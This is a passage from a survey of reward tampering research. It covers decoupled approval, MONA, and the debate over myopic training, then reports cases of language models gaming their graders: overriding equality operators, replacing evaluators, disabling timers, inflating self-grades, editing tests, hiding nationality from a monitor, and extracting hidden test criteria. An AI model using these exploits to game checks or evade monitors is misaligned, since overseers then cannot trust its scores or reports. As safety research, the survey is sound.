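The agent's beliefs must also contain the relevant facts. They can in the gridworld, because the agent sees the real diamonds before it adds any fakes, and trying to add a fifth fake clears its view again. Tracking the diamonds' true positions therefore helps a model trained to predict what the agent will see. If no possible observation revealed whether the agent had finished the task, representing that fact would not improve the model's predictions.

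### Versions that learn

Most of these results concern planners that calculate the best plan. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a post by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes an early version that learns. The agent learned separate estimates of how many rocks and how many diamonds would end up in the goal area, and followed whichever one the current reward description favoured. It didn't tamper, while a standard learner quickly did. The method relied on knowing in advance that only rocks and diamonds could matter. Everitt and his colleagues expect that developers could convert most agents that plan with a model to this kind of design fairly easily, but that agents without a model may be harder to convert.

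Whether an agent accounts for interference can depend on a detail of its learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied agents whose actions a supervisor or an accident sometimes overrides. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the best available action will follow it, so it never learns to account for overrides. Sarsa, in its usual form, uses the action that actually followed, so it does learn to account for them. Evolution strategies try variations of a whole policy and keep those that get the most reward.

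In one test, a supervisor simulated the agent before letting it do a real task, and aborted the task if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the reward. In another, the agent could disable an off switch. In a third, it could drink whisky, which gave it a small reward but made its later moves erratic.

| Algorithm | Supervised task | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
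| Q-learning | Exploits the flaw in simulation and reality, and gets caught | No | Yes |
| Sarsa | Chooses to stay in the simulation, where it can exploit the flaw | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Behaves well when simulated, then exploits the flaw in reality | Yes | No |

Q-learning earned the least and was arguably the safest, because it made the flaw obvious. It is indifferent to the off switch for the same reason that it drinks the whisky. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may also ignore changes to its reward function, while some forms of Sarsa may foresee them. That would remove only the reason to protect the function. An ordinary Q-learner still learns to tamper if it receives more reward after doing so.

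The most thorough attempt to build current-reward optimisation into deep reinforcement learning is by Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. Their agent treats each surprising experience as a proposed change to itself:

1. The agent does something and receives a reward that differs from what its learned reward model predicted.
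2. The program makes two copies of the agent and trains them for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
3. It runs both copies and scores their behaviour with the agent's present reward model and value estimates.
4. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

In the paper's version of rocks and diamonds, a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. A copy of the agent trained on an experience with the inflated reward pushes rocks. The current reward model gives this behavior a low score, so the program discards the experience. Across four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while standard learners exploited the flaws in the observed reward.

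The method needs early data that is free of tampering. In the gridworlds, the team collected this data in versions with the exploit removed. For the robots, random movement was enough because it rarely triggered the exploit. In one gridworld, 300 steps of such training protected every run, but without any such training the agent behaved like the standard learner. The check made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. In nearly all the tests, the program ran the copies in the real simulator instead of a learned model. One gridworld has a bucket that makes every tomato plant look watered, and there the method worked only when the team supplied a model that tracked the plants' true state. Hibbard's design requires the agent to have this same knowledge.

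A simpler method did almost as well. When the team removed the check and trained on rewards from a frozen copy of the first reward model, the agent matched the one trained on true rewards in five of the seven tasks. The check mattered where the frozen model contained errors. Neither method can correct a reward model that already rewards the wrong thing, and the team warn that a badly calibrated start can entrench bad preferences, which would be a learned version of the problem with the agent that walks around the user.

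*AssistanceZero* (2025), a recent method related to direct learning, uses deep reinforcement learning to train an assistant that shares its user's goal but starts out uncertain what that goal is. Researchers had considered such problems computationally intractable, but *AssistanceZero* shows that fairly complex ones can be solved. The assistant's score depends on the real goal instead of the user's approval, which removes the incentive to deceive the user. But the method needs a model that predicts how a person will respond to the assistant, so, like direct learning, it depends on a correct likelihood.

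### Why the results don't carry over to language models

Training a language model by policy gradients doesn't use R(S_t; Θ_k). The training program multiplies each update by a recorded reward, and if the model edited the grader during its attempt, that reward came from the edited version. The update is therefore the same as the ordinary agent's, and it reinforces the edit regardless of how the model reasoned about it. Langlois and Everitt didn't test policy gradients, but policy gradients, like evolution strategies, strengthen behaviour according to the reward it actually received.

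A developer can make the substitution outside the model, by grading the finished work with a copy of the tests saved before the attempt began. The training program then carries out the current-reward optimisation, but the same gap remains, since a model can still gain by giving the saved copy false inputs. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) similarly concludes that preventing tampering requires architectures in which agents can't gain control of their reward signals.

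Training on human ratings isn't direct learning either. A direct learner treats a rating as evidence about what people want, so flattering the rater would only spoil the evidence. The usual procedure instead trains the model to maximize the rating itself, or a reward model's prediction of it. Carroll and colleagues compare this to scoring an AI by the opinion people hold after it has influenced them.

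A trained network might not adopt even a perfect objective. Everitt and colleagues set this problem aside and analyse what an objective rewards. A planner in a gridworld maximises the formula its designers wrote. A language model may well plan in its written reasoning, but its developers can't directly specify the goals of those plans. They can only reward outputs, and as Mallen and Shlegeris pointed out, quite different motives can produce the same outputs. A model trained with a grader it couldn't tamper with might still try to tamper after deployment because of something it learned from its pretraining text.

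## Rewarding a different action from the one taken, and looking only one step ahead

A policy gradient reinforces tampering because the action that corrupts a rating also receives that rating. Uesato and colleagues instead have the agent carry out one action while the supervisor rates another. A later method, MONA, rates the action taken but doesn't credit it with rewards that arrive afterwards, so training doesn't reward an agent for preparing to tamper. Unlike current-reward optimisation, both methods work with ordinary policy gradients and need no model of the world.

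### Approval feedback

In both methods, a supervisor gives each action a rating, called approval, that already accounts for the action's long-term consequences. A reward for winning at chess arrives when the game ends, so the training algorithm has to determine which moves led to the win. With approval, the supervisor rates each move when the agent makes it, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest approval at each step.

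Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a sum of present and future rewards,

r_1 + γ·r_2 + γ²·r_3 + …

where the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Myopic optimisation sets γ to 0, so that each action earns only its own score. Uesato and colleagues build on a 2014 proposal by Paul Christiano for "approval-directed agents", which act on a supervisor's approval in this way.

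Approval doesn't prevent tampering by itself. If pressing a button raises the supervisor's rating, an agent that presses it receives the raised rating and learns to press it again. Kumar and colleagues describe such cases with a corrupt-feedback decision process, which adds two things to the standard Markov decision process: questions to the supervisor, and a way for the world to distort the answers. One step runs like this:

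1. In state s, the agent takes an action a and submits a query k, which names an action for the supervisor to rate.
2. The supervisor responds with honest feedback, δ(s, k).
3. The agent's action moves the world into a new state, s′.
4. The agent receives c(s′, k, δ(s, k)), where the corruption function c describes how the new state distorts the feedback.

A separate true reward, which no action can alter, measures how well the agent does the task. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the query is always the action taken, so k = a. In Kumar and colleagues' example, a personal assistant learns from its user's ratings, and corruption is the difference between the preferences the user reports and the ones the user would have had without manipulation.

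No algorithm can learn from feedback if there is no limit on how the feedback can be corrupted. For example, if corruption turns every rating into the same number, the ratings contain no information. Uesato and colleagues therefore assume that corruption adds an amount c(s′) that depends on the new state but is the same for every query. The button fits this assumption if it raises the next rating by the same amount whatever the query.

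### The algorithm and why corruption cancels

Decoupled approval changes one line of the policy gradient. At each step, the program samples an action a and a query k independently from the same policy. The agent carries out a, the supervisor rates k, and the program updates the weights using only the query:

new weights = old weights + α · (rating of k) · ∇ log π(k | s)

Uesato and colleagues compare decoupling with an alternative that is impractical but easy to understand, in which the supervisor rates every proposed action before the agent carries it out. An action can't corrupt a rating that the supervisor has already given. Decoupling offers similar protection without making the agent wait for each rating.

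The proof is short. The received rating is δ(s, k) + c(s′), so the average update is proportional to

average of δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s) + (average of c(s′)) · (average of ∇ log π(k | s))

The second term splits into a product because s′ depends on a, and the program drew k independently of a. The product's last factor is zero because changing the weights can't change the total probability of all possible queries, which is always 1. The average update is therefore the same as it would be with honest ratings.

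Suppose an agent can work, idle or press a button that adds 5 to any rating. The supervisor's true approval is 1 for working, 0 for idling and −1 for pressing the button, and the agent at first chooses each action a third of the time.

| Action | True approval | Average rating in ordinary training | Average rating in decoupled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 | 2.67 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 1.67 |
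| Press the button | −1 | 4 | 0.67 |

In ordinary training, only button-pressing receives the extra 5. In decoupled training, the agent presses the button on a third of the steps whichever action the supervisor is rating, so every action's average rating rises by 5/3. The average over all three actions is 1.67 in both columns. Work scores below that average in ordinary training, so it becomes less likely and button-pressing more likely. In decoupled training, work scores 1 above average and the button 1 below, as with honest ratings.

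A single rating can still be misleading. If the agent happens to press the button during a query about idling, the query receives a 5 and the update makes idling more likely. These errors cancel out only over many updates, so large corruptions slow learning.

Some corruptions that break the assumption are also harmless. If a button replaced every rating with a 4 instead of adding to it, the average decoupled ratings under the same starting policy would be 2, 1.33 and 0.67. These are closer together than the true ratings but in the right order. Decoupling would fail only if the agent always pressed the button, because every rating would then be 4.

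### Actions that raise only their own ratings

Corruption that favours particular queries is more dangerous. Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandising if taking it raises the ratings of queries about that action. For instance, an assistant that talks its user into liking flattery would raise the user's rating of flattery but not of anything else.

Suppose the button adds 5 only to ratings of button-pressing, and the agent presses it with probability p. A query about the button then receives −1 + 5p on average, while a query about work still receives 1. The button's average is higher than work's only if the agent presses it more than 40% of the time. At the starting rate of one third, the button's average is 0.67, which is still lower than work's.

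The outcome therefore depends on how common tampering is when training starts. In ordinary training, each press earns the full 5, however rare presses are. In decoupled training, the agent has to take the action and query it at the same step, which happens with probability p², or one step in 10,000 at p = 1%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling can prevent tampering for this reason even where their assumption fails, but they leave the proof to future work.

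### A failure in the Q-learning version

Uesato and colleagues also decoupled Q-learning, which usually picks the action with the highest estimated value. In their test, the good action had a true approval of 1, and the bad action had a true approval of 0 but added 10 to any rating. With independent sampling but no further correction, the learned estimates favoured the bad action on almost every step.

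The cause was confounding, because the current policy determines both which action the agent takes and which action it asks about. The two are therefore correlated although neither affects the other. When the agent prefers the bad action, the agent often takes it and often asks about it, so most ratings of the bad action come from periods of heavy corruption.

Suppose the agent prefers the bad action for half of training and the good one for the other half, and each time picks its preferred action with 90% probability. Ninety percent of the queries about the bad action then come from the half in which the agent prefers it, so their average corruption is 10 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 8.2. The same calculation for the good action gives 1.8. The estimates end up near 8.2 for the bad action and 2.8 for the good one.

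The correction divides the step size by the probability of the query, so rarer queries get larger steps. Both halves of training then count equally for both actions. The average corruption becomes 5 for each action, and the good action scores 6 while the other scores 5.

Uesato and colleagues ran each version 100 times from random starting estimates. With the correction, 98% of runs favoured the good action more than 80% of the time. Without the correction, 15% did, and none did when the agent always queried the action it took. The policy-gradient version needs no correction, because its average update is right at every step for the agent's current policy.

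### Tests in REALab

REALab, the simulated world that stores feedback in movable blocks, lets researchers test these methods with neural networks. The distance between two blocks, the base block and the offset block, represents a number. To write each new value, the program places the offset block relative to the base block's original position. Pushing the offset block therefore corrupts only the next reading, while pushing the base block corrupts every later one.

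In the main task, small apples in a large room are worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the attempt, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. Approval came from a network that had learned the value of each action in a version of the task with secure rewards. The network's approval didn't account for tampering, much like that of a human supervisor who doesn't recognise it.

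Uesato and colleagues counted an attempt as tampering if the written and observed values ever differed by more than 10. They trained most agents for about 100 million steps and then measured them over 5,000 attempts.

| Agent | Attempts with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
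| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is presumably accidental. The decoupled policy gradient matched that rate. But most of the improvement over ordinary training came from approval and myopia, since the Q-learning agent with plain approval tampered in only 26% of attempts. It did so only when it came across the blocks on its way to the apples, throwing one for an immediate gain and then returning to the task.

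The detector was a poor substitute. It caught every attempt in which an ordinary agent tampered, even though it hadn't been trained on that agent. But when Uesato and colleagues trained a new agent against it, the agent learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of attempts.

Decoupling made little difference in a second task, where the approval network had learned to disapprove of tampering. All the approval-trained agents, decoupled or not, tampered in 1–3% of attempts, compared with 68% for ordinary training. Decoupling matters most when the supervisor can't recognise tampering and the task brings the agent close to its feedback. In 1,000 small, randomly generated worlds with large corruptions, the decoupled policy gradient reached at least 80% of the approving agent's score in every world, while the plain version did so in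 35% of them.

These agents had an unusually good supervisor, a network that could already do the task. People couldn't rate anything close to 100 million steps, and decoupling makes their job harder because they have to judge an action whose results they never see. For a coding agent, they would have to rate a proposed repair without running it in the agent's working environment. Each main result also averages only two training runs.

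### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) developed the myopic half of this approach for language models in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). They distinguish single-step reward hacking from multi-step reward hacking, which requires at least two steps, such as covering a camera and then cheating out of its sight.

Ordinary training credits each step with its own reward and everything that follows. MONA credits it with

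r_immediate + r_approval

where r_approval is an overseer's judgement of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. To train a network this way, the program cuts each attempt into single steps and runs the usual policy gradient on each one separately. The overseer may predict what a step will lead to but mustn't wait to see what it actually led to.

Training can therefore reward a plan whose benefit comes three steps later only if the overseer sees the plan's value in advance. If preparing for a hack looks pointless to the overseer, training gives the agent no reason to do it, even when the overseer doesn't recognise the hack.

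### Three experiments with MONA

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the tests used to grade its own code. It received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote a solution. A second copy of the model rated the tests from 0 to 1 on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The solution's reward was the fraction of those tests it passed. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

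Training gave the test rating a weight of 0.1. Suppose that trivial tests lower this rating from 0.9 to 0.8 but raise the share of tests passed from 0.6 to 1.0. Ordinary training then rewards writing trivial tests (0.08 + 1.0 = 1.08) more than writing good ones (0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69). MONA counts only the weighted rating, so it rewards good tests (0.09) more than trivial ones (0.08).

Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced tests that were correct but very easy, often all with the same answer, and solutions that did little more than pass them. The observed reward was high, but the solutions did badly on separate, well-made tests. Training with MONA led to a lower observed reward but better programs.

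The second experiment was about hiding information from a monitor. The model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. Each right decision earned a reward of 1 and each wrong one earned −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

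Ordinary training exceeded that limit while almost never triggering the monitor. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the model's accuracy fell sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, the summary described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's with suspicion. The model had learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. MONA reached about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

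The third experiment is the closest to reward tampering. An agent on a small grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want it to push in one box. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both boxes. Approval was based on how valuable each position was to an agent that did the task as intended.

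Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. When it optimised only one step ahead, as in MONA, it didn't learn to block the camera. Longer horizons made blocking more common. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors there was a horizon at which it did well without hacking. Without any approval, an agent with a short horizon couldn't do the task.

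### Approval that depends on outcomes

MONA's protection disappears if the approval depends on real outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with the loan applications by replacing the overseer's judgement of each summary with a score based on whether a frozen copy of the model made the right decision from it. The model quickly learned again to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, because the frozen copy responded to it.

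Developers can choose how each step is judged. The most cautious overseer approves a step only if it would help the overseer finish the task themselves. A less restrictive overseer approves a step if it looks useful, assuming that the agent will carry on. Developers could also use a prediction market, but traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without saying why. The least cautious overseer watches the whole attempt and then passes the final reward back to each step, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

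### What short-sightedness costs

MONA usually earns less observed reward than ordinary training because it doesn't optimise total reward. This helps when the reward is flawed, as in all three experiments, but hurts when the reward is sound. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see the point of AlphaGo's move wouldn't have approved it.

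The method can still produce an agent that outperforms its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much reward as an expert if approval equals the reward the expert would expect to earn by taking over after the step. The agent chooses the best action at each step given how well the expert could continue, whereas a perfect imitator only matches the expert.

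David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, argued in an interview with Daniel Filan, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, that this could be enough for a very capable research assistant. He finds it much easier to recognise a good research proposal than to think of one. Filan found MONA's performance hard to predict and suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgement to see how far it could surpass that player. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking they thought developers could still detect and correct.

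### Tampering in a single step

MONA doesn't remove the incentive to tamper within one step. Farquhar and colleagues use causal diagrams to prove that the agent has no incentive to control later rewards but still has an incentive to control its immediate reward and the approval it receives for the current step. It could do so by misleading the overseer about what the step will achieve.

In the programming experiment, even with good tests, the model could write a solution that listed each test's input and returned the expected answer. Lindner told Filan that this sometimes happened and that a penalty for long programs limited it. He also pointed out that ordinary training on human ratings is already much like MONA, because it usually optimises one reply at a time. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings show that a model can still do a lot of manipulation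 in one or two replies.

The protection MONA offers therefore depends on what counts as a step. If a coding agent's step is a single command, that command may still overwrite a test runner. If its step is an hour's work, it can set up the tampering, carry it out and hide the evidence before anyone rates the step. Lindner recommends the longest step in which the model can't cause catastrophic harm or set up something that people couldn't undo. Shorter steps are easier to judge but need more ratings and allow the agent less initiative.

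Decoupling could help with the tampering that myopia doesn't prevent. Uesato and colleagues expected real systems to choose high-level actions that each start a long series of smaller ones, so a single choice might include tampering. Myopia gives the agent no reason to create an opportunity to tamper, and decoupling removes much of the reward for using one that already exists.

### The debate over myopic training

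Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that myopic training makes the supervisor's job much harder and provides no clear gain in safety. A program can reward AlphaGo for winning, but rating its moves one by one requires knowing what makes a move good. The supervisor would have to understand every method the agent is supposed to learn.

Ngo also pointed out that any approval function M(s, a) has an equivalent in ordinary training. If the reward is

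R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available next, then an ordinary agent's long-term value for each action is exactly M(s, a). The subtracted term cancels the value of what comes next. The best policy is the same in both cases, so an agent may need to plan far ahead to earn high approval, just as it would to earn high reward. Short-sighted training doesn't necessarily produce a short-sighted mind. Ngo's critics accepted this, and Farquhar and colleagues likewise say that MONA removes an incentive without guaranteeing how the trained model will behave.

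The equivalence assumes that the agent can't influence its feedback. If it can, an ordinary agent has a reason to seek out opportunities to tamper, but a myopic one doesn't. Ngo accepted this too but thought it mattered little, because with basic precautions an agent would be unlikely to find a way into its training code by chance, and one that broke in deliberately would already have dangerous goals. This argument was reasonable for the systems of 2020 but is less convincing for coding agents that run alongside their graders, since the kernel-writing models described earlier discovered how to fool their timers during ordinary reinforcement learning.

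Ngo's objection about manipulation is harder to answer. Suppose an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and a supervisor rates each paragraph by imagining how the book will continue. If the planned book contains persuasive propaganda for AI, the supervisor may imagine it in enough detail to be persuaded, and so approve the opening paragraph. Supervisors who can't imagine the details won't be manipulated, but they may also be unable to reward any plan whose success depends on details.

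Lindner agreed that a manipulative policy could earn the highest approval but doubted that training would find it, because each early step towards the manipulation would have to look better than honest work, and most would look odd. Filan then described an AI that happens to make a mildly intoxicating chemical. The overseer imagines feeling good after taking it and approves, so training favours slightly stronger versions. Lindner's only answer was that the future reward had leaked into the overseer's judgement.

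They agreed that the method fails when the overseer foresees the high reward but misses what is wrong with the plan. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward won't approve the plan, and neither will one who sees the problem. Lindner considers this failure unlikely in one person's judgement but plausible in a prediction market. Filan gave the example of an AI that hands a goal to another optimiser, such as a company. The overseer can tell that the company will probably reach the goal, but not how.

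Defenders of myopic training also argue that it tolerates mistakes better. A small error in a reward function can make a disastrous strategy score highest, and the agent searches for whatever maximises the total. A small error in approval rarely has that effect, because the overseer would have to approve each step. In the boat race described earlier, a person rating the steering would probably not have approved of going in circles. Ngo replied that a supervisor who watched that closely could just as well correct the rewards. That is true of errors the supervisor notices. MONA's programming experiment tested errors the supervisor misses, using the same flawed ratings in both kinds of training, and only the model trained the ordinary way exploited the flaw.

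That result may depend on luck in the ratings. Filan asked why MONA didn't also learn to write trivial tests, which are correct and easy to produce. Lindner thought that the rating model rated thorough tests slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. If both kinds had received the same rating, MONA would not have favored either, and the model's existing habits would have determined which it wrote. A human overseer may also slightly prefer work that looks sensible, but the experiment didn't test how small the difference in ratings can be before the protection fails.

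### Later work

By 2026, surveys listed MONA among the standard proposals against reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), for instance, recommends it against deception by agents that work over many steps. There is much less evidence from realistic tasks. Lindner told Filan that his team had started with more complex coding and multi-agent settings, but the models of the time explored too poorly for reinforcement learning to work there. He expected that such tests had since become much easier.

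*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) revisited the camera grid. It confirmed the main result from the published data, then compared five kinds of approval: the ideal one, a noisy version, a deliberately flawed version, and two learned classifiers. Agents trained with learned approval never blocked the camera, but they became much worse at the task. Training lasted only 768 to 3,072 steps, so these agents may not have learned enough to cheat or to do the task well.

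## What trained language models have done to their graders

The agents that pushed blocks in REALab and those that covered the camera on MONA's grid were in small simulated worlds. Large language models have also interfered with graders that developers use in practice. Most published cases come from tests, but in some the altered score went into the model's weight update.

### Scoring code within reach

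METR ran into the problem in 2025 while testing how well new models could develop software and do AI research on their own. The agents wrote and ran code, and on some tasks they could read the entire scoring program. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the grading in several ways:

- On a task that asked for a fast GPU kernel, o3's code searched the chain of functions that had called it, found the correct answer that the scorer had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled the command that makes the timer wait for the GPU to finish.
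- In another run, o3 overrode PyTorch's equality operator, so the scorer found a match whatever o3 had submitted.
- On a task about programming-contest problems, o3 replaced the function that evaluates solutions with one that always reports success, and submitted a trivial program.

Replacing the evaluator is plainly tampering, and so is disabling the timer's wait command, which falsified a measurement the grader relied on. Returning the stored answer is copying, as in Sakana's memory leak. The equality trick is a real case of the always-equal object described earlier, and whether it counts as tampering depends on what the designers assumed. METR had tried to make its tasks robust to cheating and surely meant to keep the comparison under its own control, so the trick counts as tampering here.

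METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30% or more. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. These figures are for an early version of o3, and they include copying and other loopholes as well as tampering.

METR suggests that the model cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, which makes the function easier to bypass and may also give the model the idea of bypassing it. But RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran them with different agent software. METR didn't vary the scorer's visibility separately, so the factor of 43 doesn't measure the effect of visibility alone.

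None of these scores changed o3's weights. METR infers that o3 learned to cheat during training, where cheating earned reward, and kept cheating in tests that resembled its training environments. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces reasoning in which OpenAI's models considered such tricks during training. One model planned to disable the function that checked its work: "We can circumvent verify to always return true."

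### Models that set their own reward

The most direct way to study the effect on the weights is to let a model choose its own reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. The experiment had three conditions, which differed in what the training program used as the reward. In two of them, the model answered and then graded its answer from 0 to 1.

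| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward | Average grade minus measured quality, for summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score | – |
| Honest | Yes | An external score | 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | 0.92 |

When Llama's own grades set its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while measured quality stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, reward and quality were both about 0.20. Quality suffered because the policy gradient updated the weights for the answer and the grade together, so a grade of 1 reinforced the answer before it even when that answer was bad.

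The two self-grading conditions used the same prompts, so the difference of 0.37 between them comes from the model's control over its reward. The remaining 0.55 is overconfidence that no reward had encouraged, though part of it may come from the scale. The external score measured overlap with the wording of a reference summary, and even a good summary scores well below 1.

Africa and Ting report much less inflation for film reviews, about 0.20, and suggest that ambiguous tasks make manipulation more attractive. But inflation can't exceed 1 minus the model's accuracy. A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly and always gives itself full marks has an inflation of 0.20, so the smaller figure doesn't necessarily mean that the model graded itself more honestly. Mistral answered 75% of the arithmetic questions correctly while inflating its grades, so a model can learn the task and the manipulation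 together.

This is closest to input tampering, since the reward function received a grade that misrepresented quality. The model needed no ingenuity, because the experimenters had given it control of the reward. The experiment therefore shows that training reinforces this kind of tampering, but not that a model would find a way to control its reward on its own.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a less direct form of reward tampering, which a team presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026. Models answered questions and reported whether their answers were right, and an auditor checked some of the reports. When audits were rare, the models learned to claim success even when their answers were wrong. Suppose a claim of success earns 1 unless an audit finds it false, in which case it earns −1, and admitting a mistake earns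 0. If the auditor checks a fraction a of these claims, a false one earns 1 − 2a on average, so lying earns more than admitting a mistake when the auditor checks fewer than half of the claims.

In another of the team's experiments, models submitted their code inside a structured file that an automated grader read. They learned to change a score field in the file instead of solving the task. This is reward tampering in the narrow sense, and training used the altered score to update the models' weights. The models found such exploits during ordinary reinforcement learning without being told to cheat, though the researchers had planted the weaknesses.

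A model that had learned one exploit generally did better at exploits in other tasks or discovered them sooner. Training a second model on a cheating model's outputs also made the second one cheat more. The exploits often spread while the models were getting better at the real task, so a developer who watched only performance on that task could have missed them.

### Rewriting the test

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, give rates for different ways of interfering with a test. They trained Qwen3-8B on a number puzzle in which the model must combine given integers, using each once, to reach a target. The prompt contained a blank solution function and a test function, and the model had to return both with the solution filled in. The program gave full reward if the returned solution passed the returned test. The model could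 therefore earn the reward in three illegitimate ways:

- It could replace the test with one that always passes.
- It could remove the part of the test that checks whether the solution uses each integer once.
- It could change the numbers in the solution function and solve an easier puzzle.

The first two are tampering, since the model changes the program that determines its reward. The third leaves the test unchanged but gives it a different puzzle to check, which is closer to input tampering.

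Ward and colleagues first used supervised training to make the model try to cheat more consistently. Before reinforcement learning, it cheated in 4.7% of its attempts. With no countermeasure, it learned to substitute a trivial test in most attempts. The team then penalised every attempt in which a monitor detected a trivial test. The model stopped using trivial tests entirely, but it removed the integer check in about 26% of attempts, up from 1.6% before reinforcement learning. The monitor couldn't detect this second trick, so a developer relying on the monitor would have found no cheating.

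The penalty lowered the reward for one kind of tampering but not for the other. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. The prompt made tampering unusually easy by asking the model to return the test, but the weight update would reinforce an undetected trick in the same way wherever a model could find one.

### Anthropic's study of production environments

These experiments used small models and tasks built for the purpose, but *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, used coding environments from the company's real training runs. The researchers taught a pretrained model about possible exploits through prompts or invented documents, then trained it by reinforcement learning in environments they knew a model could exploit. The exploits included two described earlier, the always-equal object and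 the doctored configuration file. The model learned to use them, and each success raised the reward used to update its weights.

Around the time the model learned to hack its coding tasks, it also misbehaved more in other ways that the tasks didn't reward. According to Rogero's summary, it became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback then removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested the model only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved.

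One remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that hacking was allowed. The model still learned to hack, but the hacking no longer led to the wider misconduct. A partial explanation is that a policy gradient update makes an act more likely in the situation where it earned reward, and that situation includes the prompt. Editing a test earns the same reward with or without permission, but with permission the update strengthens an act that follows instructions rather than one the model may recognise as forbidden. Strengthening an act that the model recognises as forbidden may encourage other forbidden acts.

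Rogero notes that researchers still don't have a good understanding of why permission works, and that Anthropic recommends it only alongside other defences. Rogero also cites 2026 work by Dubiński and colleagues, who found that common interventions can hide this kind of misalignment until something in the context triggers it.

Permission to hack during training may also affect how much a model hacks afterward. Ward and colleagues tried several prompts giving such permission in their number puzzle, then removed them for testing. With the most effective prompt, the model hacked less than it did without any countermeasure, but it still hacked. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding, which concerned the spread of hacking to other misconduct.

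The Anthropic study is the strongest evidence that rewarding such exploits in realistic training can change a model's behaviour more broadly. It is weaker evidence of how often models start hacking on their own, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the exploits and chose environments that contained them. Faisal (2026) reports in the news article *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Anthropic published further research in August 2026 in which cheating learned during training again led to more serious misalignment.

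### More capable agents in 2026

By 2026, agents were making greater efforts to obtain hidden grading information. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks, often by trying to extract the grading criteria from the testing software. On another task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a secret set of tests. Forkast, a news site, reports that METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had previously tested with the same agent software. According to Rogero, METR therefore didn't consider the results a robust measure of what the model could do.

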